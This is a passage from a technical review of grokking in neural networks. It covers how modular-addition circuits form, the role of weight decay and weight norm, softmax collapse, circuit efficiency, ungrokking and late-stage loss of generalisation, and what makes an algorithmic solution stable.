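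Neither experiment suggests that a network has to be in an unusually flat region to generalise. In one, the generalising network was sharper than the memorising network it came from. In the other, the curvature rose after generalisation without any loss of accuracy. A sharp solution can still be simple in the sense that it is easy to compress. Fan and colleagues think this may be why their sharp solutions generalised, and they cite experiments in which networks became easier to compress as they grokked.

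Flatness can still be a useful guide among solutions to the same training set. Fan and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that reduces the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the current weights. It led to solutions with larger volumes and modestly better test accuracy. The gains were largest on a task of classifying points on a spiral with little training data. In their image experiments, though, networks trained on more data were more accurate but sharper when measured on the small dataset.

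Long's models A and B would allow a more direct test of his suspicion. They are the same size and both finished training under full-sequence loss, so one can compare them on the same landscape. One would estimate λ and the training loss for each model on the same sequences, preferably for several seeds, and calculate which has the lower free energy. The landscape would statistically favour that model's solution. If it were model A, which uses the step-by-step algorithm, the path that training took would have to explain why model B did not learn that algorithm.

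## How an algorithm replaces a memorised solution during training

Researchers can follow the change from memorised answers to an algorithm most closely in modular addition, because they know what the finished network computes. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a small transformer that had grokked, then examined earlier stages of its training to see when the algorithm had appeared. The algorithm had been developing for thousands of steps while memorised answers still determined the output.

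Their transformer had one layer and learned addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers, all in one batch, so each epoch was a single training step. They used AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, and set the learning rate to 0.001 and the weight decay to 1. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the held-out pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

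### Addition on a circle

Imagine the 113 numbers as evenly spaced marks on a circle, so that adding b means moving b marks further round. The network does this at several frequencies. At frequency k, it gives the number a the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113, so counting through all the numbers goes round the circle k times. The calculation has three steps:

1. The embedding, which turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, supplies the sine and cosine of wₖa and wₖb.
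2. Attention and the small sub-network combine these into the sine and cosine of the summed angle, using the identities

   cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

   sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb)
3. The output weights give each possible answer c a score, which is a weighted sum of cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) over the frequencies.

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A single frequency would not be enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high. At frequency 14, an answer off by eight gets 0.998, since 14 × 8 is 112, almost one full turn. The network mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer off by eight would score about 1.4.

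Nanda and colleagues checked this description by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its outputs raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. When they blocked the directions through which the five frequencies reach the output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability. They found broadly the same algorithm in networks with different depths, prime moduli and amounts of training data.

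### The algorithm grows out of sight

Once the researchers knew the five frequencies, they could return to earlier stages of training and calculate the loss with part of the output removed. Restricted loss keeps only the terms that belong to those frequencies, so it falls as the algorithm becomes able to give good answers by itself. Excluded loss removes only those terms. They measured it on the training pairs, where it stays low while memorised answers are enough and rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm.

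| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation, here addition on a circle. The training loss stayed flat while the circuit formed. Held-out accuracy jumped only in the cleanup phase, when the network lost its memorised answers.

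A simplified example shows how a gradual change can look sudden. Suppose the algorithm adds A to the score of the correct answer for every pair. The memorised part adds M to the score of the correct answer for a training pair, but for a held-out pair it adds M to the score of an arbitrary wrong answer.

| A | M | Lead of the correct answer, training pair | Lead of the correct answer, held-out pair |
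|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | −4 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The training loss stays constant in this example. Held-out accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% when A overtakes M, even though A and M both change smoothly. In a real network, M differs from pair to pair, so accuracy rises over many steps.

The two measures can be used only after training, because one of them depends on which frequencies matter in the finished network. Nanda and colleagues could not use them to predict when a network would grok, and other tasks would require different measures.

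### Whether the network changes basin

The result started a dispute in an online forum. *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* argues against a common picture of grokking, in which a network settles in a memorisation basin and drifts along the bottom until it happens to reach the algorithm's basin. The post suggests imagining the loss landscape as the sum of two landscapes, one for each solution. The wider basin would dominate any plot, but with so many dimensions, gradient descent could go down both at once. A basin visible in a plot would then correspond only to the solution that currently has the most influence on the output.

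One commenter replied that this is no evidence against linking basins to algorithms. They argued that two points are in the same basin only if they run the same algorithm with the same intermediate representations. A half-built algorithm mixed with memorised answers would count as a different algorithm, so each added piece of circuitry, even one that gets a single extra training answer right, would move the network into another basin. The network would pass through dozens of basins or more between fitting the data and grokking.

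Much of this disagreement is about definitions. In the reply, each basin has one algorithm by definition, so no observation of grokking could count against that claim. If a basin is instead defined by where training leads, then a network's basin depends on how it is trained. With weight decay, Nanda and colleagues' network was already in the algorithm's basin at epoch 1,400, because training took it from there to the algorithm. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint, so without one the same weights would probably belong to another basin. The second definition is the useful one for Long's claim about a stable basin, since stability concerns where training leads.

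Other parts of the dispute depend on evidence. The flat training loss during circuit formation suggests that this network did not have to cross a barrier. The post also claims that the gradient pointed slightly towards the algorithm almost from the start. The published phases don't establish this, because restricted loss stayed high for the first 1,400 epochs and the network was not yet using the final frequencies. The commenter expects the network to end up in the largest basin, but volume measurements for modular arithmetic conflict on this.

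Commenters on the post also discussed experiments in which curved low-loss paths, but no straight ones, connected networks that used different mechanisms. If that result holds, one connected low-loss region can contain several algorithms. It is not known whether larger networks also build one solution underneath another.

### Weight decay as the driver

In these runs, weight decay probably moved the network from the memorised solution to the algorithm while the training loss was flat. Weight decay favours smaller weights among all those that fit the data. At each step AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1, the factor is 0.999, so a weight that the gradient doesn't affect halves in about 693 steps.

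Over the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, decay alone would shrink such a weight to about a three-thousandth of its size. The memorised answers lasted longer because the gradient kept restoring them. The gradient on the correct answer's score is proportional to one minus that answer's probability. As the algorithm contributes more to the score, the probability rises, the gradient restores the memorised part less, and decay shrinks it a little further. Decay also shrinks the algorithm's weights, but these help with all of the roughly 3,800 training pairs, so the gradient supports them more strongly for their size.

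The measurements fit this explanation. The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. Networks with less weight decay took much longer to grok.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) plotted the loss landscape against the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). For each norm, they trained a network while rescaling its weights back to that norm after every step, then recorded the training and test loss it reached. The training loss was L-shaped. It was high at small norms, where the network could not fit the data, and close to zero above a certain norm. The test loss was U-shaped, with its minimum near a norm w_c. At norms above w_c, many networks fit the training data without generalising.

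A network that starts at a norm w₀ well above w_c quickly reaches a nearby solution that fits the training data. After that, only weight decay moves it. If the norm shrinks at a rate γ per step, it reaches w_c after about

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

With γ = 0.001, shrinking to a third of the starting norm takes about 1,100 steps, and half the decay doubles the time.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a small network that learned to imitate another network from 100 examples. When its starting weights were twice the usual size, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to the weight decay, but the time to fit the training data did not depend on weight decay. When the starting weights were half the usual size, the network generalised quickly at every weight decay setting. They also delayed generalisation on ordinary tasks by combining large starting weights with few examples. One network fit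 1,000 film reviews within about 100 steps but did not start to generalise until about step 1,000.

Arithmetic networks grok even when their starting weights are of normal size. *Omnigrok* attributes this to how the network represents the numbers. With an arbitrary representation, the later layers have to learn on the order of p² separate cases for addition modulo p, but with an orderly one they need only about p. A weight norm that suits the arbitrary representation at the start is therefore too large for the orderly one. As this predicts, the networks' weight norm rose during overfitting and later fell below its starting value, and holding it at a small value almost eliminated the delay before generalisation.

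However, the one-dimensional picture includes only one network at each norm, the one that the constrained training happened to find. Other networks with the same norm can generalise very differently.

### Formulas for the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turned a similar formula into a theorem. If V_mem is the squared norm when the network has memorised the data and V_post the squared norm after it has generalised, the delay is proportional to

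(1/γ) · ln(V_mem / V_post)

up to constant factors, where γ is the rate at which the squared norm shrinks. The proof assumes that the memorising solution has the larger norm, that the network reaches it first, and that the network's output changes almost linearly with its weights from then on. It also treats the training gradient at a memorising solution as zero. This is a strong simplification, because how long memorised answers last depends on the small gradient that still supports them.

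The researchers tested the formula in 293 runs, mostly with one-layer transformers on modular addition:

| Test | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten runs modulo 97 | A mean delay of 1,251 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Seven moduli from 53 to 127 | The delay rises with the logarithm of the norm ratio | A correlation of 0.91 |
| Weight decay cut from 1 to 0.1 | Ten times as long, if the norm ratio stays the same | Six times as long |
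| Learning rate cut from 0.002 to 0.0001 | Twenty times as long, if the norm ratio stays the same | About 120 times as long |

They also used the formula to predict the delay in the ten runs in the table and 50 new ones, all modulo 97 with the same training settings. The predictions were off by 35% on average and too long in 57 of the 60 runs. The formula therefore gives the right order of magnitude under familiar settings, but its predictions in the learning-rate test were badly wrong. Truong and colleagues suggest that the norm ratio itself changes with the learning rate, and that the final stage of generalisation also takes longer at very low rates.

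The squared norm fell at a rate of about 0.0014 per step. The paper compares this with ηλ = 0.001 and concludes that AdamW amplifies weight decay by 41%. Another possible reading is that the gradient partly counteracts the decay. Unopposed decay would shrink each weight by a factor of 0.999 per step and its square by a factor of about 0.998, so the squared norm would fall at a rate of about 0.002, faster than observed.

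The runs also support the idea that the algorithm starts to form early. In five of the networks, only about 12% of the output pattern lay outside the finished algorithm's frequencies before they generalised. The researchers would expect roughly 80% to 90% for a random lookup table. A built-in tendency of the architecture towards such frequencies may explain some of this difference.

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved a delay from start to finish in a simpler model, ridge regression. It fits a weighted sum of fixed features φ(x), with a penalty on large weights:

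L(θ) = (1/2n) Σ (θ · φ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

When there are more features than training examples, some directions in weight space have no effect on any training prediction. The random starting values in these directions still cause errors on new inputs, and only weight decay removes those values.

Suppose a model has two weights, its only training example involves just the first, and the right answer is always zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.001, the first weight halves in about 7 steps and the second in about 6,900. The training error disappears almost at once, while the error on new inputs that involve the second weight lasts for thousands of steps.

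The theorem covers any rule that the features can express exactly. It requires enough examples, enough features, random starting weights and some mild conditions on the features. Gradient descent then fits the training data early, does poorly on new data for a while, and later does well on new data while still fitting the training data. Weak enough weight decay can make the delay between fitting the training data and doing well on new data arbitrarily long. In experiments with two-layer networks, the delay depended on the training settings in qualitatively the same way.

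Ridge regression has no algorithm that could replace a lookup table, and because its features are fixed, it cannot move from lazy to rich training. The theorem proves that slow cleanup alone can cause a long delay, but it cannot explain how a circuit forms.

### Holding the norm fixed

If the delay were only the time the norm takes to shrink, a network whose norm could not shrink would never generalise. Truong, Doan and colleagues tested this prediction on modular addition in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026). The norm-separation law comes from the same group, so the paper is not an independent check.

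The researchers first trained small networks without constraining the weight norm. On addition modulo 59, the networks generalised when their norm was between 54.8 and 56.4, whether they trained on 30% or 65% of the addition table. The researchers then repeated the training from the same starting weights, but rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of its usual value at grokking.

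The networks still generalised, with norms either above or below the usual value, but a larger norm made them slower:

T ∝ e^(αρ), with α ≈ 7.5

Increasing the norm by 10% of its usual value therefore roughly doubled the time. The formula fitted well for ρ between 0.85 and 1.15, but above about 1.25 the time rose less steeply. α was about 15 in a transformer without layer normalisation, an operation that rescales the numbers inside the network. Layer normalisation reduces the effect of the weights' overall size on what the network computes, and the relationship changed when it was used. Rescaling the weights only once, after memorisation, changed the time to grok by at most about 15%.

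Grokking thus does not require a falling norm, even in a standard arithmetic task, though a high norm slows it down. The norm w_c in *Omnigrok* looks more like the norm a freely trained network happens to have when it generalises than a threshold it has to reach first.

Rescaling cancels the uniform shrinkage that weight decay causes, so something else must have favoured the algorithm in these runs. Perhaps a network with a fixed norm can lower its training loss further only by using the same total weight more effectively. This would favour the algorithm if it needs less weight than memorised answers to reach the same confidence. The experiment did not test this, because the researchers changed the norm but not the circuits.

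### Grokking without weight decay

*Omnigrok* itself reports a case of delayed generalisation without weight decay. A network was trained to predict a property of molecules from 200 examples, with starting weights three times the usual size, and its test loss fell sharply around step 10,000. Liu and colleagues attributed the drop to an implicit bias in the training method but did not identify the bias.

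Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, suggest why weight decay so often seems indispensable. A network usually turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. If the correct one of 113 answers scores 5 and the others score 0, its probability is 57%. Doubling every score raises this to 99.5% without changing which answer scores highest. So once a network gets all the training examples right, it can keep lowering its loss just by scaling up its outputs, usually by increasing its weights. The researchers found that after overfitting, the gradient pointed mainly in the direction that scales up the outputs, which slowed the learning of anything else.

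Rounding error eventually stops the network from learning. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 gives 1. So when the correct answer's score leads all the others by about 16, the others no longer affect the softmax total. The loss on that example and the gradient for the correct answer then become exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

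In a network with two hidden layers, trained on addition modulo 113 without weight decay, generalisation stopped when collapse began. Collapse began earlier with smaller training sets and with 32-bit rather than 64-bit arithmetic. When the network trained on 40% of the addition table, collapse came before held-out accuracy had improved at all. Artificially setting the gradient for the correct answer to zero stopped generalisation in much the same way, which is good evidence that collapse causes the failure.

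Two fixes restored generalisation:

- StableMax replaces eˣ in the softmax with x + 1 for positive scores and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones, so that large scores no longer swamp the rest. Networks then grokked without weight decay while their weight norm rose substantially.
- ⊥Grad removes the part of each gradient that only scales up the outputs. Networks trained this way generalised quickly, without the initial period of overfitting.

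Growing outputs can therefore delay or prevent generalisation. Weight decay counteracts both effects by limiting the size of the weights, so it may help partly by keeping the network learning at all. However, StableMax changes the loss function, so the networks that used it trained on a different landscape.

Collapse may also explain why Nanda and colleagues' networks needed weight decay while the best-known run of Power and colleagues did not. That run trained on half of its table, compared with 30% for Nanda and colleagues' networks, and collapse comes later on larger training sets. The input encoding also matters. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the separate symbol for each number with a random string of 14 binary digits, the table became harder to memorise, and training and test accuracy rose together.

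Truong, Doan and colleagues cite other exceptions, in which networks grokked while their weight norms increased or under penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights. A low weight norm is evidently only one of several properties that can go with generalisation.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, from October 2026, analyses a delay that needs neither weight decay nor rounding errors. Each input contains one faint but perfectly reliable feature, εy, where y is the correct label (+1 or −1) and ε is small. It also contains d features of pure noise, z. The model is

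f(x) = u · v · εy + w · z

The noise features are much stronger, so the model quickly uses them to get most of the training labels right. The contribution of the reliable feature, θ = εuv, grows slowly because the feature is faint and because u and v start small. With n training examples and no weight decay, once the noise weights have settled,

dθ/dt ≈ 2ε(1 − d/n) · θ(1 − θ)

In one of the paper's settings, n is 400, d is 360 and ε is 0.01. If θ starts at 0.001, it takes about 3,450 units of training time to reach one half, or a tenth of that if the signal is ten times as strong. As θ grows, it leaves less error for the noise features to fit, so their weights shrink in proportion to 1 − θ, even without weight decay. Adding weight decay can make the result worse. Here, even a weight decay of λ = 0.001 keeps the model from ever reaching 95% test accuracy.

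This kind of delay occurs only if the noise features cannot fit the labels completely. If there are more noise features than examples, they can fit every label, so no error remains to make θ grow and the model never generalises. Grokking networks that memorise their whole training set may be closer to this second case, where something other than training error has to drive the change.

### Which part of the delay each account explains

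| Account | What it explains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Progress measures | Why held-out accuracy stays low while the algorithm grows | How long the growth takes |
| *Omnigrok* and the norm-separation law | Why weaker weight decay usually means a longer delay | How networks grok at a fixed or rising norm |
| Ridge regression | How long harmful leftovers take to fade | How a new algorithm forms |
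| Fixed-norm experiment | How strongly the norm affects the speed of grokking | What drives the change when the norm is fixed |
| Numerical stability | Why learning slows after the network fits the data, and why it can stop | Why further learning leads to the algorithm |
| Faint-signal model | Why a useful feature can be slow to gain influence | How a network discovers that feature |

In Nanda and colleagues' main run, 12,600 epochs passed between the end of memorisation and the end of cleanup. Circuit formation, when the network builds the algorithm, took 8,000 of them, and cleanup took the other 4,600. Theories about how the remains of the memorised solution fade apply most directly to cleanup. The evidence about circuit formation is weaker. The fixed-norm experiment shows that the norm can change the total time, but not which phase it affects, and the faint-signal model starts with a useful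 feature that a transformer would first have to build.

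## When an algorithmic solution is stable

Long called the step-by-step algorithm a stable basin because his networks kept it when he switched the training loss from answer-only to full-sequence. "Stable basin" can refer to at least four properties, and a solution can have some of them without the others.

### Four meanings of "stable"

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| Training that starts in the solution stays there | Train for much longer with the same settings, checking regularly that the network still computes the algorithm |
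| Training that starts nearby returns to it | Add noise to the weights, resume training, and see whether the algorithm comes back sooner than a network with random weights would learn it |
| The training objective, weight decay included, favours it over memorisation | Compare the loss plus the penalty on large weights for both kinds of solution, on the same examples |
| Training from random weights reaches it | Train many seeds for a long time and count how many find the algorithm |

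Where the loss is flat, gradient descent leaves the weights where they are, but it doesn't bring them back after a perturbation. At the bottom of a basin, it does bring them back after a small perturbation, even if there is lower loss nearby. The solution with the lowest loss may lie in a narrow basin that training rarely reaches.

The tests should measure what the network computes rather than its exact weights, since many weight settings carry out the same algorithm. For Long's task, a test could check for the intermediate states he found with the logit lens.

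Long's second phase is evidence that training stays in the solution even while the weights change to fit the other tokens. But the evidence covers only his runs, which ended when the networks stopped improving. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the training loss was flat for thousands of epochs while one solution replaced another, so a flat loss doesn't mean a network has finished changing.

The second phase leaves the other three properties open. Long did not disturb the weights or compare the training objective for the two solutions. Every network that kept the algorithm in this phase already had it at the start, so the phase cannot show what happens from random weights. Lasting until the end of a run also doesn't show that a solution is a stable basin. By that test, the solution that model B reached after training under full-sequence loss throughout would be one too.

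### Confidence per unit of weight

The best-developed theory concerns which solution the objective favours. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from two opposing pressures. A network that already fits its training data can still lower its loss by increasing its weights, but weight decay shrinks them. Together these pressures roughly amount to minimising

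L(θ) + (α/2)‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the weight norm and α is the strength of the decay.

A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores for the correct answers with a small weight norm. Suppose two circuits both raise the correct answer's score by 10, but one has a squared norm of 100 and the other of 400. If α is 0.005, the penalties are 0.25 and 1. Both circuits give the same loss on the training examples, so the network can lower the sum of loss and penalty by strengthening the first circuit and weakening the second.

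To check that efficiency could produce grokking, Varma and colleagues built a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one that gave the right answer for every input and one that was right on the training inputs but confidently wrong on the rest. Training adjusted only how strongly each table contributed to the output. The generalising table needed less weight for the same contribution, but its contribution grew more slowly at first, and the simulation grokked. When the researchers made the generalising table need more weight than the other for the same contribution, its contribution never grew. When they let both contributions grow equally fast, the training and held-out losses fell together.

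The cheaper circuit doesn't have to replace the other completely. In the simulation, a table that contributes with strength w has a squared norm of

P² · w^(2/κ)

where P is the norm at strength 1. The constant κ describes how fast outputs grow with the weights, so that doubling all the weights multiplies the outputs by 2^κ. The grokking simulation used κ = 1.2, with P = 1 for the generalising table and P = 2 for the memorising one. The cheapest way to reach a total strength of 9 is then to take 8 from the generalising table and 1 from the memorising one. This costs 36, compared with 38.9 for the generalising table alone. If κ is 2 or more, the cheapest option is to use the generalising table alone.

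### The critical dataset size

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the number of training examples. A network that computes the rule gets a new example right without changing its weights. A network that memorises will usually get the new example wrong, and it needs more weight to store the answer. Memorising therefore becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while the algorithm's efficiency stays the same.

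The critical dataset size is the number of examples at which memorising and the algorithm are equally efficient. As a simplified example, suppose memorising takes one unit of squared weight per example and the algorithm takes 1,500 units in total. The critical size is then 1,500 examples. With 500 examples, memorising takes a third as much squared weight as the algorithm, and with 3,000 it takes twice as much.

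Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113 with one-layer transformers. They trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised. They trained others on large datasets to get networks that used almost only the algorithm, and checked that the circular addition method accounted for over 95% of the size of these networks' scores. They varied the weight decay, the seed and the number of examples, then compared the norms of networks that gave the correct answer the same score.

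As predicted, the memorising networks needed larger norms as the number of examples grew, and the algorithmic networks did not. But results varied a lot between seeds, and some memorising networks were more efficient than algorithmic ones. Each run can find a different version of either circuit, so a single critical dataset size is only an approximation.

Varma and colleagues point out that when a task has few possible inputs, even the complete set may be too small to make the algorithm more efficient than memorising. This could be true of Long's task, if he trained his networks with weight decay. The task has only 46,656 six-element sequences, and nobody has measured whether that is above the critical size.

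The other doubt is that the step-by-step algorithm also competes with parallel ones. To compose six elements step by step, a standard transformer needs a copy of the 36-entry table in each of five layers, while composing them in pairs needs copies in only three. The objective may not penalise a copy equally in both cases, but it could well favour an algorithm over memorisation without favouring the one Long wanted.

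### Taking examples away

The theory predicts that a network can lose the algorithm if training continues on a small enough subset of the original examples. Memorising those examples takes a smaller weight norm than computing the rule, so training should shift the network back towards memorised answers. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking.

Networks were trained on the full table of 12,769 pairs and then trained further on only a subset of it. The experiment used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds for each. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the removed pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed perfect. At intermediate sizes, accuracy on the removed pairs settled between those two values.

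This forgetting happened without any new training material, which is often what makes networks lose old skills. The theory also predicted that accuracy would drop sharply around a particular subset size, and that this size would not depend on the strength of the weight decay, because penalising all weights more heavily doesn't change which circuit needs less weight. Both predictions held for modular addition, where the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. The researchers also tried nine other tasks from modular arithmetic and the composition of permutations. Accuracy fell on many of them, often to nearly zero, and on most the drop came at the same subset size whatever the weight decay.

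This is strong evidence that an algorithmic solution can be stable on one dataset and unstable on another. Long's second phase didn't test this, because he changed the loss and not the supply of examples. One could test it by training model A, which learned the step-by-step algorithm, on smaller and smaller fixed sets of sequences and recording when its intermediate states disappear.

### Partial generalisation near the critical size

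Close to the critical size, the theory predicts that a network may either settle on one circuit or keep a mixture of circuits and answer only some of the held-out examples correctly. Varma and colleagues call the mixed outcome semi-grokking if it appears long after the network has fitted its training data.

They looked for partial generalisation in 200 runs from random weights, with ten seeds for each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six runs clearly ended with it, including one at 83%. This is weaker support for the theory than the ungrokking result, because six runs are few and the theory didn't require a mixture.

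Varma and colleagues guess that many of the partly generalising runs would have generalised further with more training. In one run, trained on 1,532 pairs (12% of the table), held-out accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Then the network's weight norm dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100%. The researchers suggest that the network had found a more efficient version of the algorithm.

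The two sets of experiments also show how much the starting point matters:

| Where training started | Pairs at which held-out accuracy was about 70% |
|---|---|
| Random weights | About 2,000 |
| A network trained on the full table | About 800–1,000 |

So a network that already has the algorithm can keep much of it on less than half the data a new network needs to reach the same accuracy. Some of the new networks were still improving when their runs ended, which may explain part of the gap.

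On small datasets, the networks that started with the algorithm also always ended with a lower training loss than those started from random weights, so training from random weights had failed to find a better solution for the same data. Long may have seen something similar, where model A corresponds to the network trained on the full table. If model A has a lower final full-sequence loss and a lower weight norm than model B, then the algorithm is the better solution under the training objective, and model B failed to reach it.

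### When the learning rate decides

Stability also depends on the size of the training steps. Large steps can overshoot a minimum where the loss curves steeply, so a network that stays in a basin at one learning rate may leave it at a higher one.

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* applies a related idea to two-layer networks near the boundary between memorisation and generalisation. Once such a network leaves the lazy regime, each hidden unit at first learns independently. Its incoming weights w change so as to increase a quantity called the energy:

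E(w) = ½‖Ỹᵀσ(Xw)‖²

Here X contains the training inputs, Ỹ contains the correct answers with their averages subtracted, and σ is the function that turns a unit's input into its output. The energy is high when the unit's output is strongly related to the correct answer. Training increases a unit's energy, so stable features are at peaks of this landscape rather than at low points.

When a network whose units square their inputs trains on the full table for addition modulo an odd number M, every peak corresponds to a single frequency of the circular method. With complex-valued weights, 2M − 2 hidden units with these features can reproduce the whole table. For M = 127, that is 252 units, compared with 16,129 for a network that uses one unit for each pair.

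The paper proves that these peaks probably survive if the network trains on a random sample of on the order of M log M pairs. With too few examples, the landscape can change so much that the peaks correspond to memorised pairs. At intermediate sample sizes, both kinds of peak can exist, and the training settings can determine whether the network memorises or settles on an algorithm.

In one experiment, networks trained on 3,225 pairs modulo 127, or 20% of the table. With the Adam optimiser at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, they learned frequencies and generalised. At 0.005, they reached solutions that had much higher energy and did not generalise. Averages over 15 seeds for three moduli showed the same tendency near the boundary. According to the paper, small steps keep a network within the basin of the generalising solution, while large steps let it move to a memorising one.

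The memorising features had higher energy, so by this measure the algorithm can be locally stable without being the best solution available. However, energy describes individual hidden units, so this does not establish that memorisation had the lower overall objective. Because the runs started from random weights, they show which solution training reached at each learning rate, but not whether raising the learning rate would move a network away from the algorithm after it had found it. This would be easy to test in Long's second phase.

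### Losing the rule late in training

A network may also stop generalising even when its data stays the same. Prakash and Martin (2026) call this anti-grokking in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*. They trained a three-layer network on 1,000 handwritten digits, with starting weights eight times the usual size and no weight decay, for 10 million steps, much longer than most grokking experiments run.

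Accuracy on new digits rose after about 100,000 steps and peaked at around a million. It then fell to about 50% by the end of training, although training accuracy remained perfect. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, held-out accuracy fell from an average of 97% to 68%. The networks still kept much of what they had learned, since chance is 10% for digits and about 1% for the addition task. The abstract therefore overstates these falls when it describes them as a collapse to chance.

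Softmax collapse, the rounding problem that Prieto and colleagues found in networks without weight decay, cannot explain the result for digits. That network used 64-bit arithmetic and a squared-error loss, which doesn't involve softmax.

Prakash and Martin looked for the cause in the weights. They randomly shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement, and calculated the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from the shuffled weights. These eigenvalues measure how strongly the layer amplifies its input in different directions. Random matrix theory predicts a range for them, and a few extremely large weights are probably the cause of any eigenvalue far outside it. Prakash and Martin call these outlying eigenvalues correlation traps.

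The digit network had no traps until its late decline, when an average of 7.5 appeared in the first layer and one in the second. Some weights had also grown very large in magnitude, including one of about −14.8. The first layer had developed patterns that looked like particular digits, which suggests that the network had begun to match new images against stored examples.

Traps are a useful warning sign, but they may not be enough to cause a large drop in accuracy. When the researchers repeated the digit experiment with a weight decay of 0.01, two traps still appeared in the first layer and one in the second, but accuracy fell only slightly from its peak and stayed high for a long time. The drop may have been small because there were fewer traps. To establish whether traps cause the decline, someone would have to remove the extreme weights from a declining network and see whether it recovers.

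The theory of circuit efficiency does not predict this loss of generalisation in the digit network, because the dataset stayed the same and no weight decay penalised inefficient circuits. Weight decay seems to help a network keep a general solution as well as find it, though it may not always be enough. In the run with 1,532 pairs, which used weight decay, the held-out loss began to rise again about 14 million epochs after full generalisation, and Varma and colleagues do not know why.

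*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) predicts that anti-grokking will show hysteresis, meaning that reversing the change in conditions would not take the network back along the same path. The paper's runs last at most 50,000 steps, which is too short to test this.

An ordinary run can also be too short to reveal a late decline. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a two-layer network with weight decay on addition modulo 97. It reached 99% held-out accuracy at step 33,000 and was still at about 99.35% at step 400,000. This is good evidence that the solution lasted, but it comes from one seed, and the digit network had not begun to decline by step 400,000 either.

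### How often small networks get there

A single network that fails to grok may have had an unlucky seed, too little time or unsuitable settings. Very small transformers train quickly enough to repeat an experiment many times. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, used one with 11,856 weights that had already trained briefly on ordinary text. It learned addition modulo 10 from 80 of the 100 possible pairs. In a follow-up, Ootani trained networks of three sizes from random weights, with 12 seeds for each setting. The table gives the share of runs that grokked:

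| Weight decay | 12,000 weights, text training first | 12,000 weights, random start | 1 million weights, random start | 50 million weights, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | – | – | – |
| 0.01 | 27% | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| 0.3 | – | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| 1.0 | 0% | – | – | – |

In the first study, too little or too much weight decay prevented most networks from grokking. In the follow-up, Ootani did not see grokking decline at high weight decay and concluded that the earlier training setup had caused the decline. That conclusion seems premature, because the earlier networks failed to grok at a weight decay of 1.0 and the follow-up tested values only up to 0.3.

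The difference at a weight decay of 0.01 is also hard to attribute to the starting weights alone, because training was limited to 1,500 epochs in the first study and 15,000 in the follow-up. Ootani suggests that networks with so little weight decay may need more time, in which case even the 50-million-weight networks might eventually reach an algorithmic solution.

Neither study tests well whether grokking lasts. The first counts a run as a success if its held-out accuracy ever reaches 70%, even if it falls again afterwards. The follow-up requires 70% at two evaluations in a row, which rules out a brief peak but not a later drop. Both studies could answer this by also reporting how many successful runs ended above 70%.

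The first study also shows that rounding alone can change a run. Ootani repeated 300 runs with a different number of processor threads, which changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers. One network's best accuracy fell from 80% to zero, while another's rose from 25% to 100%. Ootani takes this as a sign that the generalising basin is shallow, but small differences early in training could also send a network into either of two deep basins. Measuring the basin's depth would require disturbing networks that had already generalised.

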